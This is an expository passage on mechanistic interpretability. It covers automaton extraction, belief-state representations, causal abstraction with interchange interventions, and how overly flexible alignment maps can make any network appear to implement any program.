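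The network's output can determine which states count as different. If the output depends only on whether $h_t$ is at least ½, minimising any of these automata leaves the same two states. The method of Weiss and colleagues also distinguishes states by output, because L\* separates two states only if the network classifies some continuation of them differently. An observer's choice of groups can't add states to the final automaton, although a poor choice may stop the search too early. Casey's theorem also limits the observer's choice, since a network that robustly recognises such a language must have regions that match the automaton.

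This reply answers Kolen about the function the network computes, but only partly about its internal program. In the example, the two-state automaton predicts every output but doesn't show that the network also stores the earlier bits. Merrill and Tsilivis's rule is a better guide to the internals because it merges states only if they are close in the hidden space and have the same output.

### Can we check that the two are equivalent?

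Marzouk and de la Higuera proved that no algorithm can decide in every case whether a ReLU recurrent network and a probabilistic automaton give all strings the same probability. For any Turing machine, they construct a network that simulates it, one step per symbol, with a unit that stays at 0 until the machine halts. While that unit is 0, the network ends the string with probability ½ at each step and otherwise adds another *a*, so a string of $n$ a's has probability $1/2^{n+1}$. A one-state automaton can give every such string this same probability, so the two are equivalent exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide for every machine.

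Like the Siegelmann–Sontag proof, this one assumes unlimited precision. At fixed precision an exhaustive comparison is possible in principle, but 100 hidden units of 32 bits allow up to $2^{3200}$ states. Marzouk and de la Higuera also show that approximate comparison is decidable if the network's probabilities add up to 1. One can check whether the network and the automaton give any string probabilities that differ by more than $c$ by going through the strings until those that remain have a total probability of at most $c$ under both. This comparison is NP-hard even for strings up to a given length, and it remains so at limited precision.

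Undecidability means that no general test for equivalence exists, but it doesn't rule out a proof for a particular small network, such as one of those that Lan, Geyer and colleagues evolved. For larger networks, agreement on many strings is evidence of equivalence, and a single counterexample refutes it. The search by Weiss and colleagues can end without finding a counterexample even when one exists.

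### Sequences stored by magnitude

In 2024, Róbert Csordás and colleagues trained gated recurrent networks to read a sequence of symbols and repeat it. The smallest networks stored symbols from different positions along the same directions in activation space, with a different magnitude for each position. Many tools for reading hidden states look for a separate direction for each piece of information, so they can fail on networks like these.

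Writing the digits 3, 7 and 2 as the single number 3.72 works in a similar way. No linear function of that number returns the middle digit for every sequence. Reading the middle digit requires subtracting the 3, multiplying the remaining 0.72 by ten and taking the whole part. A linear probe would therefore miss information that a short program can extract. Clustering wouldn't help much either, because every sequence has its own value.

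Csordás and colleagues addressed this problem by fitting a decoder that accounts for the scale of each position. They could use the scales to change a stored symbol, which shows that the network uses this form of storage. Their larger networks stored the positions in separate directions, so linear tools may work better on large networks than on small ones. When a linear tool finds nothing, we can conclude only that the network doesn't store the variables in separate directions, since it may still have a program that stores them another way.

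### Beliefs about a hidden source

In the examples so far, a fixed rule determines the right answer. But data often come from a source with hidden states, and a network can only estimate which state the source is in. *Computational mechanics*, a theory of optimal prediction, describes what a good predictor of such data has to keep track of.

Suppose a source has two states. In state H it emits a 1 with probability 0.8, and in state L with probability 0.2. After each symbol it switches state with probability 0.1. The observer sees only the symbols and begins with even odds. After a 1, Bayes' rule raises the probability of H to 0.8, and the possible switch lowers it to 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. Continuing in this way gives:

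| Symbols read | Probability of H | Probability that the next symbol is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.740 | 0.644 |
| 11 | 0.835 | 0.701 |
| 110 | 0.547 | 0.528 |

In general, if $\eta$ is the row of probabilities for the hidden states, the update after symbol $x$ is

$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}, \qquad \text{here with}\quad T^{(1)} = \begin{pmatrix} 0.72 & 0.08 \\ 0.02 & 0.18 \end{pmatrix}$$

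Each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ and moving from one state to another. Multiplying the row by the column of ones $\mathbf{1}$ adds up its entries, and dividing the row by this total makes it sum to 1.

An observer of this two-state source can have infinitely many beliefs about its state, because each further 1 brings the probability of H closer to about 0.872 without reaching it. A finite automaton extracted from a good predictor would therefore have more and more states as the groups became finer, although the program behind them is just this formula and a few numbers.

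The theory predicts that the activations of a well-trained network will contain these beliefs. The first test in Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, used a source with three hidden states. A belief about three states is a point in a triangle, and for this source the possible beliefs form a fractal. Shai and colleagues trained a transformer only to predict the next symbol, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional activations to the correct beliefs. The mapped activations formed the fractal. They also did so when the researchers fitted the map on 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest, but not when they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs. The fractal emerged gradually during training.

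For this source and the two-state one above, a network could be representing only its prediction of the next symbol rather than its beliefs. Another source distinguishes the two. It emits two random bits, then 1 if they differ or 0 if they are equal. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first was, but an observer who knows where the groups of three begin has to remember the first bit to predict the third. Distances between the network's fitted representations closely matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less well ($R^2 = 0.31$). The beliefs were spread across the transformer's layers, so no single layer represented them well.

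Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, extended the test to LSTMs, GRUs and simple recurrent networks. They found essentially the same arrangement of beliefs in each architecture, and untrained networks fitted it poorly. No model with finitely many ordinary hidden states can exactly produce two of the sources they used, but a few numbers can describe beliefs about these sources using the mathematics of quantum states or a generalisation of it. The networks themselves are ordinary software. In transformers and LSTMs, similarities between the fitted beliefs matched those in the compact description with an $R^2$ of at least 0.99. For the two unusual sources, a conventional approximation based on the last three symbols reached only 0.36 to 0.56.

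These results are good evidence that networks learn the variables of a compact predictive model. Some of this is unsurprising, because a recurrent network must retain all the relevant information about the past to predict optimally. The linear representation of beliefs is more informative, because training didn't have to produce it. A hand-built transformer solves the three-bit task perfectly without representing beliefs linearly.

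Shai and colleagues acknowledge that finding beliefs in a network's activations doesn't show how the network updates them. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) begins to explain these updates by interpreting attention as moving information among the possible beliefs.

The sources in the 2024 experiments had only three to five states and two or three symbols. For a board game or natural language, a full list of state probabilities would be far longer than the network's vector of activations. A network could use a shorter list by tracking independent parts separately. Ten independent two-state sources have 1,024 joint states, but ten probabilities are enough to describe beliefs about them. *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026) finds that transformers divide their representations this way.

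Evidence from large language models is more limited. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) gave Llama 3.2 lists of random numbers and found that after about 100 numbers, the model's predictions approached the true distribution. The model's activations lay on curved surfaces that reflected the mean and spread of the numbers, and moving the activations along those surfaces changed its predictions. The curvature is another reason to doubt that linear tools are always adequate.

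Nobody knows the process that generates ordinary text, so there are no known correct beliefs to compare a network's beliefs with. A recurrent network trained on product reviews developed a unit that tracks sentiment, but sentiment is at most a small part of what produces a review. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) searched a pretrained language model for groups of features arranged like beliefs over a few hidden states. Only one group both predicted the text and changed the model's behaviour when altered, and the paper calls this result preliminary.

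## What does it take for a network to implement one particular program?

Correct outputs don't show which program a network implements, as with the two networks for "if *x* then *y* else *z*". Several programs can also solve a task that psychologists use to test abstract reasoning in children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is yes if the objects match in both pairs or in neither. For two identical squares followed by a circle and a triangle, the answer is no. One program compares the objects within each pair and then compares the two results. Another keeps a copy of the first object and does all the comparing in its last step. A third looks up the answer for the four objects in a table. With a fixed set of objects, all three give the same answers.

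In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) distinguish explanations that only match a network's outputs from those that also match its intermediate steps. For example, an automaton extracted with L\* has to match the outputs, but the method doesn't require the network's hidden states to change in step with the automaton's.

### The forward pass as a trivial answer

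The *forward pass*, the series of multiplications, additions and nonlinear functions that turns an input into an output, describes every step of any network. We know it exactly, but it explains nothing, because it is what we wanted to explain. Seiller likewise argues that a network's full list of matrices is not an informative algorithm, since people expect an algorithm to be intelligible and short enough to communicate. At the other extreme, a program with the single step "apply the function that this network computes" is just as true and just as useless. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, show that both extremes satisfy a formal definition of an interpretation, so the definition alone can't select a useful one.

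Between the extremes, a network can implement several programs at once, at different levels of detail. Seiller's definition, in which code fills in each operation of an algorithm, allows for this. For example, any program that finds greatest common divisors by repeated subtraction also implements the less detailed algorithm that repeatedly takes remainders. But a program can implement that less detailed algorithm without using subtraction.

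This definition suits programs written as text. A trained network doesn't come divided into pieces of code, so we need another way to find the parts that correspond to a program's steps.

### Programs and networks as causal models

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, look for those parts by changing them. They treat both the program and the network as *causal models*. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for each one that computes its value from other variables. If the objects in the pair-matching task are 0s and 1s, the first program above has seven variables. Four are the inputs $A_1$ to $A_4$, and the others are

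$$B_1 = [A_1 = A_2], \qquad B_2 = [A_3 = A_4], \qquad C = [B_1 = B_2]$$

where a bracket is 1 if the statement in it is true and 0 otherwise. In a network, each unit is a variable, and its weights determine its rule.

An *intervention* overrides a variable's rule, for example by holding $B_2$ at 0 whatever $A_3$ and $A_4$ are. The most common kind in networks is the *interchange intervention*, or swap. We run the network on a *source* input and record some of its internal values, then run it on a *base* input, replacing the corresponding values with the recorded ones.

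To compare the two causal models, we assign a group of units to each variable of the program, along with a function that converts the units' values into the variable's value. Some units may be left over. The program is a *constructive abstraction* of the network if

$$\tau(\text{Run}(\mathcal{L}_i)) = \text{Run}(\mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)})$$

for every intervention $i$ on the groups that has a counterpart in the program. Here $\mathcal{L}$ is the network, $\mathcal{H}$ is the program, $\tau$ converts the network's values into the program's, and $\omega$ converts interventions in the same way. In other words, changing the network and then converting the result gives the same values as making the matching change in the program.

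### A network that matches pairs

Geiger, Harding and Icard give a small ReLU network as an example. It has two hidden layers of four units each:

$$
\begin{aligned}
h_1 &= \text{relu}(x_1 - x_2) & g_1 &= \text{relu}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)\\
h_2 &= \text{relu}(x_2 - x_1) & g_2 &= \text{relu}(h_3 + h_4 - h_1 - h_2)\\
h_3 &= \text{relu}(x_3 - x_4) & g_3 &= \text{relu}(h_1 + h_2)\\
h_4 &= \text{relu}(x_4 - x_3) & g_4 &= \text{relu}(h_3 + h_4)
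\end{aligned}
$$

$$y = \text{relu}(g_1 + g_2 - 0.99\,g_3 - 0.99\,g_4)$$

The answer is yes if $y$ is 0 and no if it is positive. The units $h_1$ and $h_2$ correspond to $B_1$, which is 1 if they are equal, and $h_3$ and $h_4$ correspond to $B_2$ in the same way. The output corresponds to $C$. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the program.

For the base input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first pair differs and the second matches, so the answer is no. For the source input (1, 1, 0, 1), the first pair matches and the second differs, so the answer is again no. If we run the network on the base input but take $h_3$ and $h_4$ from the source, the program predicts yes, because $B_1$ and $B_2$ are then both 0.

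| Run | $h_1, h_2, h_3, h_4$ | $g_1, g_2, g_3, g_4$ | $y$ | Network | Program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base (1, 0, 1, 1) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Source (1, 1, 0, 1) | 0, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 1, 0, 1 | 0.01 | no | no |
| Base with $h_3, h_4$ from the source | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | 0 | yes | yes |

The swap combines parts of two runs that both output no, yet the result is yes, so the swapped units can't simply be carrying the source's answer. The same agreement holds for every possible swap, because $h_1 + h_2$ is always 1 if the first pair differs and 0 if it matches, $h_3 + h_4$ does the same for the second pair, and $y$ depends only on these two sums.

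If every input is 0 or 1, the network works without $g_3$ and $g_4$. It needs them when objects can differ by varying amounts. For the input (0, 3, 0, 1), both pairs differ, so the answer should be yes. But $g_1 + g_2$ is 2, because one difference is larger than the other. Subtracting 0.99 × (3 + 1) brings the total below 0 and gives the right answer. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) describes a larger version of the network that needs this correction because it represents each of three shapes by two random numbers. The paper comes with code that checks the network against the program for all the swaps, including 531,441 in which both comparisons come from other inputs.

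The swaps use values from real runs because the network implements the program only for values that its inputs can produce. Suppose we set $h_1$ and $h_2$ both to 1, which no input can do. They are equal, so the conversion rule gives $B_1 = 1$, a match. But their sum is 2, and the rest of the network treats any positive sum as a difference. If the second pair matches, the program's answer is yes, but $y$ is 0.02, so the network's answer is no.

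### Rotating before grouping

The hand-built network keeps each comparison in its own units, which trained networks rarely do. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate the difficulty with a tiny network for "*p* and *q*":

$$h_1 = 0.94p - 0.34q, \qquad h_2 = 0.34p + 0.94q, \qquad \text{out} = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8$$

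A positive output means true, and the network is right in all four cases. We can test whether $h_1$ stores *p* and $h_2$ stores *q* by taking (0, 1) as the base and replacing $h_1$ with 0.60, its value for (1, 1). If they did, the network would now have *p* = 1 and *q* = 1, and the output would be positive. The output is −0.26, so the network does not store *p* and *q* this way.

The network stores *p* and *q*, but it spreads each over both units. The pair $(h_1, h_2)$ is $(p, q)$ rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate it back, replace the first coordinate and rotate it forward again, the output is 0.08, as the program predicts.

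Geiger, Harding and Icard call such a change of variables a *translation*. It is a one-to-one function from the values of the network's variables to the values of new variables. They say that a network implements a program if the program is a constructive abstraction of some translation of the network, where the translation comes from a class we choose. We might allow only rotations of a layer, for example, or all invertible functions.

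The choice of class can decide whether a system counts as implementing the program. Suppose a circuit has two internal variables. $D_1$ is 1 if the first pair matches, and $D_2$ is the final answer, computed directly from all four inputs. The output copies $D_2$, and nothing uses $D_1$. If we define $B_1 = D_1$ and $B_2 = [D_1 = D_2]$, we get exactly the pair-matching program, even though most people would say that this circuit doesn't answer by comparing two comparisons. Holding $B_1$ at 0 then means holding $D_1$ at 0 and giving $D_2$ a new rule, "1 if $A_3$ and $A_4$ differ". This intervention rewires the circuit, whereas a swap in the hand-built network only changed two values.

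A class limited to rotations excludes this translation, because $[D_1 = D_2]$ is not a linear function of $D_1$ and $D_2$. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that if we allow any translation, practically any network that solves a task implements every program for it. So the claim that a network implements a particular program is incomplete unless we specify which translations are allowed.

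### What networks trained on the task contain

Geiger, Wu and colleagues trained ReLU networks with three hidden layers on the pair-matching task. Each object was a random list of four numbers, and the networks were always right, even on objects that were not in the training data. To find out which program a network used, they kept its weights fixed and trained a rotation of one hidden layer. Gradient descent adjusted the rotation so that swaps in the new coordinates matched the effects that a candidate program predicted as closely as possible. They call this *distributed alignment search*.

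The score is the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network and the program give the same answer. Guessing would score about 50%. The table shows the best scores in the first hidden layer for three candidate programs, each of which solves the task perfectly.

| What the program stores before its last step | After a rotation | Groups of neurons, by search | Neurons closest to the rotation |
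|---|---|---|---|
| Both comparisons | 100% | 60% | 73% |
| The first comparison only | 99% | 64% | 60% |
| The identity of the first object | 52% | 50% | 46% |

A rotation matched the program with both comparisons perfectly, while no tested grouping of individual neurons came close. The neurons closest to the rotation matched the program better than any grouping found by the search, because the search covered only blocks of neighbouring neurons. The program that stores the first object did no better than chance. A further rotation also failed to find that object's identity inside the part that stored the first comparison (51%). The network had kept whether the objects matched but not their identities, at least in any form a rotation can find. In the second hidden layer, no rotation scored above 67% for both comparisons, presumably because the network had already begun to combine them.

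These are the best of three runs, scored on the same data that Geiger, Wu and colleagues used to train the rotation. A rotation of 16 neurons has 120 adjustable angles, so the rotation itself might have created the match. To check this, they ran the search on networks with random weights. The score rose above chance only when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16 input numbers, which gave the search far more random structure to exploit. The match in a layer of 16 neurons is therefore good evidence about the network itself, but the same score in a very wide layer would be weaker evidence.

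### What a perfect score can miss

A perfect score can still be misleading about what the network stores. Geiger, Wu and colleagues also studied Google's language model BERT after training it to decide whether one sentence implies another that differs by one word. "A man is in a taxi" implies "a man is in a car", but the implication fails if both sentences contain "not". The candidate program works out whether one word implies the other, checks for a negation, and reverses the result if it finds one. This program scored 100% in BERT's ninth layer.

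But a second rotation split the part that supposedly stored "taxi implies car" into two smaller parts, one for each word, with 98% accuracy. At that point BERT still stored the two words and had not yet reduced them to a relation. The first test couldn't detect this, because swapping both words together has the same effect as swapping the relation between them.

A network can also pass every swap test on the units we have assigned to a program while other units affect the output, as Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) point out in *InterpBench*. Suppose the program computes $3x$ and then adds 2. A network might have three units with the values $3x$, $x$ and $-x$, and output their sum plus 2. If we assign the first unit to the program's intermediate value, every swap gives the predicted result, because the other two units cancel. But changing either of those two units changes the output,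 even though neither corresponds to anything in the program.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) proposes a stricter relation in which each rule of the program must correspond to its own part of the network. In the hand-built network, separate units compute $B_1$ and $B_2$, so each comparison has its own part. After a rotation, the same neurons may contribute to both comparisons. How often trained networks satisfy the stricter relation is an open question.

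More than one program can also pass the ordinary test on the same network. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found that several programs can match one part of a network, and several parts can match one program. Some of this is harmless, as when one program is a more detailed version of another. Otherwise, a high score for one program is weak evidence that the network implements it until its serious rivals have been tested the same way, as in the table above.

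### Networks whose program we know in advance

We can also build a network around a known program and test whether a method finds it. Tracr is a compiler that turns programs in RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to those of a transformer, into transformer weights. The compiled network implements the program by construction. Unlike in a typical trained network, most of its weights and activations are zero, and each direction in its activations represents at most one variable. A method that works on a compiled network may therefore fail on a trained one.

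Gupta and colleagues therefore trained new transformers to copy the compiled ones. During training they made the same swap in both networks and penalised any difference in output. They also swapped values in the parts that should play no role, and penalised any resulting change in output. They trained their 16 main networks until both kinds of swap gave the right result every time on held-out inputs. Without the second penalty, some parts that should have played no role had large effects.

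Researchers can use the collection, which has grown to 86 transformers, to test methods that search for the parts of a network responsible for a task. On these networks, a method called ACDC was clearly better than one version of another method, subnetwork probing. Earlier work had left that comparison uncertain. We can't learn from the collection whether ordinary training produces such tidy programs, because the training here forced each network to adopt one. Forcing a network to adopt a program doesn't always work, either. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same procedure to 30 further programs and kept only the eight networks that passed its checks. The guarantee also covers only inputs like those used in training, because the idle parts may become active on others.

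*Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (Huang, Bakalova and colleagues, 2026) works in the opposite direction, from an ordinarily trained network to a program. The method rewrites a small trained transformer as an equivalent RASP program, which is at first as complicated as the network, and then uses interventions to find a small part of it that is enough for the task. In transformers that still worked on inputs longer than those in training, it often found a simple, readable program. This is more direct evidence that ordinary training can produce short programs, though only for small networks and tasks that a short program can solve.

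### Starting from an algorithm and training further

In *Specific Algorithmic Interpretability of Neural Networks* (October 2026), Zhang, von Seeger and colleagues take an approach between building a program into a network and searching for one after training. They start with weights that exactly implement the *scattering transform*, a known algorithm for describing textures. The transform filters an image with small wave patterns of different sizes and orientations, takes absolute values, filters the results again, and averages over regions of the image. They then train the network on real images, with a penalty on how far the weights move from their starting values.

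Many architectures copy the structure of some algorithm. An explanation based on that structure fits the network whatever its weights are, so it can't show what training has changed. Zhang and colleagues call this *generic* interpretability. They aim for *specific* interpretability, in which the explanation depends on the actual weights.

They also prove that the gap between the error rates on training images and new images is at most roughly proportional to $R/\sqrt{M}$, where $R$ is the distance the weights may move and $M$ is the number of training images. Halving the distance gives about the same guarantee with a quarter of the images. This bound resembles the earlier one based on program length, except that a network now counts as simple if it stays close to an algorithm chosen in advance.

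With very little training data, the network did better than both the same architecture started from random weights and the scattering transform without further training. Networks that changed less during training tended to have a smaller gap between training and test accuracy. On the dataset least like textures, a different trainable version of the scattering transform overtook the network as the amount of training data increased. After training, the filters still looked like wave patterns.

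So a known algorithm can be a good starting point, and training doesn't have to erase it. But distance between weights is an imperfect measure of whether a network still implements the same program. In the hand-built pair-matching network, changing the two weights of −0.99 to −1.01 makes $y$ zero for every input of 0s and 1s, so the output is always yes. Reordering the hidden units changes many weights by a large amount but leaves the program the same. Swap tests on the trained texture network would be stronger evidence of which program it implements than the appearance of its filters.

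### Do two networks share a program?

Sun and Toneva try to determine whether two networks implement the same program without first identifying that program. If a small network turned out to work like a large one, for instance, researchers could study the small one instead. They call two interpretations equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

Researchers can't check every network, so they sample. They change parts of network X that don't affect its output, creating variants that should still implement X's program, and do the same for network Y. They then check whether a variant of X is closer to another variant of X or to Y. Two networks are close if a linear function can convert the activations of each into those of the other. If X and Y share a program, both outcomes should be equally likely, and the score, called *congruity*, is near 1. If variants are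 always closer to other variants of the same network, congruity is 0.

They tested this on transformers that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for the task, four that sort the list and two that look for duplicates by counting. They then trained 100 networks for each program with the method from *InterpBench*, all at least 96% accurate. Networks with the same program had high congruity. Congruity averaged 0.43 between networks with different sorting programs, and 0.01 between networks with sorting programs and those with counting programs. The 0.43 average is consistent with the idea that programs can share a general approach but differ in the details, like the Clock and Pizza procedures for modular addition.

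For pretrained language models, Sun and Toneva used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier studies had found that OpenAI's GPT-2 models solve this task in one way and the Pythia models in another. Congruity was consistent with this finding, averaging 0.13 between the families and 0.73 and 0.92 within them, even though the models ranged from 85 million to 2.9 billion weights. Two of the Pythia models were unexpectedly similar to GPT-2 models, and Sun and Toneva could only guess why.

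High congruity is indirect evidence of a shared program, because it compares activations and doesn't test a program's steps. Sun and Toneva prove bounds that connect congruity to a shared program, but the bounds rest on several assumptions and loosen as the description of the program gets coarser. The language-model result also depends on the earlier studies, because Sun and Toneva made their variants by changing the parts that those studies had classified as irrelevant to the task.

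## Can any network be read as implementing any program?

To say that a network implements a program, we need an alignment map, a function that translates the network's activations into the program's variables. If we allow any map, almost any network that solves a task implements every program for that task, so the claim becomes nearly trivial. Philosophers encountered a similar problem decades ago when they asked whether a stone or a wall could implement a program.

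### A stone that tracks parity

In *Representation and Reality* (1988), Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical object implements every finite automaton. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), John Searle gave the example of the wall behind him, which he said was running the word processor WordStar because some pattern in the movements of its molecules had the same structure as the program.

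For example, a two-state automaton tracks whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. It reads 1011 over a few hours, while a stone in the sun warms from 10 to 14 degrees.

| Read so far | State of the automaton | Temperature of the stone |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | even | 10 |
| 1 | odd | 11 |
| 10 | odd | 12 |
| 101 | even | 13 |
| 1011 | odd | 14 |

If "even" means 10 or 13 degrees and "odd" means 11, 12 or 14, the stone goes through the automaton's states in the right order. The same method works for any automaton and any object that never returns to an earlier state. But we had to run the automaton ourselves to choose the labels, so they already contain the whole run. The stone supplies only a series of distinct states to label.

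David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a proper mapping must also hold for inputs that did not occur. If the second bit had been 1, the automaton would have been back at "even" after two bits, but the stone would still have been at 12 degrees, which we labelled "odd". A program's state usually has several components, and Chalmers also required each component to map to its own part of the object. The pair-matching program, for example, needs separate parts for its two comparisons.

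Even a voice recorder can meet the first requirement. It stores every bit played to it, so it ends up in a different state for every string. If we label each state with the parity of the string's 1s, the labels are correct for every string, including those that are never played. But the recorder only stores the string, and we compute the parity when we assign the labels.

Geiger and colleagues offer causal abstraction as a more precise version of Chalmers's idea. When we replace the value of one part of the system with its value from another run, the output must change as the program predicts. The recorder can't meet this requirement, and one might expect that no choice of labels could meet it on its own.

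### Why a flexible enough map always works

Denis Sutter and three co-authors proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the labels can achieve it after all. Their theorem concerns any program for a task and any network that meet five conditions:

1. We can number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts, and of pictures with a fixed set of colours.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
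3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that make the network give that answer.
4. The network is large enough to give each of the program's variables its own neuron, in an order that fits the program's steps, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

Every such network and program has an invertible alignment map under which every swap of values from real runs changes the output exactly as the program predicts. The paper also proves that transformers with random starting weights meet the second condition with probability 1, if their numbers have unlimited precision.

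The pair-matching task with objects 0 and 1 shows why the theorem holds. It has 16 inputs, which we can number by reading the four digits in binary, so that (1, 0, 1, 1) is 11 and (1, 1, 0, 1) is 13. Since no layer loses information, the activations determine this number. The map can translate the activations for input $n$ into the coordinates $(n, n, n)$, with one coordinate for the first comparison, one for the second, and one spare. Each coordinate identifies the whole input, so it determines the value of its variable.

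Swapping the second coordinate of input 13 into base input 11 gives (11, 13, 11). No input produces this combination, so we can map it back to any activations not yet in use. The first pair of input 11 differs and so does the second pair of input 13, so the program outputs yes, and we choose activations for which the network also outputs yes. There are 16³ = 4,096 combinations of coordinates, and 16 of them come from real inputs. For each of the other 4,080, we likewise run the program and pick unused activations that give the same output.

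The argument is the same for infinitely many inputs. Activations are real numbers, so each answer has more activations available than there are combinations to fill in.

After a swap, the map supplies the answer, and the network only has to turn suitable activations into "yes" or "no". We would fill in a different table for a different program. The map's labels work like those on the voice recorder, except that they also control the output.

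### Perfect scores for networks that can't do the task

A proof that a map exists doesn't show that training can find it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore used *reversible networks* as alignment maps in its experiments. Every step of these networks can be undone, and they can represent complicated non-linear functions. Sutter and his co-authors trained them to make swaps match a candidate program, as distributed alignment search trains rotations, and then tested them on swaps outside the training set.

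One experiment repeated the original tests of distributed alignment search on the pair-matching task, with the same three candidate programs and similar three-layer networks. When the maps were rotations, the scores for the two programs that store comparisons dropped sharply in the third layer. When the maps were reversible networks, both programs scored nearly 100% in every layer. Where a variable seems to be located can therefore depend on which maps we allow.

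The most complex maps also reached over 80% on networks with random weights, where guessing would give about 50%. As training went on, simpler maps reached high scores too.

The third candidate program, which stores the identity of the first object, stayed near 50% with every kind of map. Follow-up tests suggest that the maps were too small, so this is probably not a counterexample to the theorem. Among 1.28 million random inputs, no two produced the same activations, so the network still had the information. But activations could be very close together when two inputs had the same results for both comparisons. In the third layer, the smallest distance between two such inputs was about 0.0003, compared with 0.015 for inputs whose comparisons differed. A map trained on only 1,000 swaps got over 99% of them right, but with 1.28 million it never passed 55% even on its training data. Geiger and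 colleagues write that the maps in these experiments were strikingly difficult to find, which is a fair description of this program but not of the other two.

The most informative test used networks whose program was known in advance. Let $P$, $Q$ and $R$ stand for three comparisons between objects. Two programs give the same answers:

$$(P \text{ and } Q) \text{ or } (Q \text{ and } R) \;=\; Q \text{ and } (P \text{ or } R)$$

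The first program stores "$P$ and $Q$" and "$Q$ and $R$" before its last step, and the second stores $Q$ and "$P$ or $R$". Sutter and his co-authors forced one network to use the first program and another to use the second. When the maps were rotations, each network matched its own program almost perfectly in the layer where they had built it in, and matched the other only about 75% and 65% of the time. When the maps were reversible networks, the wrong program matched about as well as the right one.

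They then tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million weights on naming the person who receives something, as in the sentence about John and Mary. The candidate program has one internal variable, which records whether the giver is the first or the second person named, and it outputs the other name. Only the two larger models, with 160 million and 410 million weights, learned the task. But with a reversible network as the map, the program perfectly matched untrained models of all four sizes. It also matched the two smaller trained models, though less well.

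The 410-million-weight model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. A map with eight layers scored nearly 100% at every stage, even before training. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later, and a rotation came close only for the fully trained model. These results held for most of the five versions of the model, each trained from a different random start, but no map worked well for one version that had learned the task.

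The results for untrained and small models go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network solves the task. These results are possible because the score counts only runs with a swap. Without a swap, translating the activations into the new coordinates and back leaves them unchanged, so the network still gives the same wrong answer. After a swap, the map can produce activations that lead to the right answer. A model can therefore score 100% on swaps while doing no better than chance on ordinary sentences. Strictly, the program isn't an abstraction of such a model, because an abstraction must also match the runs without a swap.

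In these cases the map had learned the task in place of the model. For the smallest untrained model, the map's error stayed level for a long time and then dropped suddenly after about 6,000 steps, resembling the training of a network that groks.

### Allowing only linear maps

The usual way to avoid this problem is to allow only rotations or other linear maps. The theorem's construction needs a very irregular map, so it doesn't work with linear ones. Rotations also picked out the right program in the test with $P$, $Q$ and $R$. The restriction has some independent support too, because each layer of a network starts by taking weighted sums, so later layers can easily use a variable that has its own direction.

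But some networks, such as the small recurrent networks that store symbols by magnitude, don't store their variables this way, so a linear map can miss a program they implement. Geiger and colleagues know of no such case in a large pretrained language model, at least for variables that interventions have shown to affect the output.

Linearity may also be the wrong test for which changes of coordinates to allow. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) consider a network in which each of the program's variables has its own block of coordinates. They prove that applying any invertible function within a block, even a non-linear one, preserves every abstraction built on those blocks. Reordering the coordinates also preserves these abstractions, if we keep track of where the coordinates go. Every other change breaks at least one abstraction.

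Suppose, for example, that two blocks hold one bit each, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and we change to the coordinates

$$y_1 = x_1 \oplus x_2, \qquad y_2 = x_2$$

Holding $x_1$ at 0 now means copying $y_2$ into $y_1$, so the value we set for one variable depends on another. Mixing blocks causes this problem. The result doesn't show which blocks to start with, but it suggests that the mixing matters more than the non-linearity.

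Linear maps can also mix directions, and *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that this can produce false matches. The paper considers an absurd program that writes "is" after a man and "are" after a woman. Suppose a language model has a neuron $g$ that is −3 for a man and 3 for a woman, and that nothing later in the network uses. The model writes "are" if another neuron, $n$, is positive and "is" if $n$ is negative. Rotating the two neurons by 45 degrees gives, apart from a scale factor, the coordinates $g + n$ and $n - g$.

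| Run | $g$ | $n$ | $g + n$ | $n - g$ | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The man" (base) | −3 | −1 | −4 | 2 | is |
| "The woman" (source) | 3 | −1 | 2 | −4 | is |
| Base with $g + n$ from the source | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 | are |

The reverse swap sets $n$ to −4, and the model outputs "is". Both swaps have the effect the absurd program predicts, although the model never uses $g$. The rotation has combined two unrelated directions, one that separates the inputs and one that controls the output. Sutter and Yao's team call the result a *parasite feature*. They prove that an invertible linear map can always create one if the first direction separates the inputs cleanly enough and the second controls the output. For rotations, the proof needs stricter conditions.

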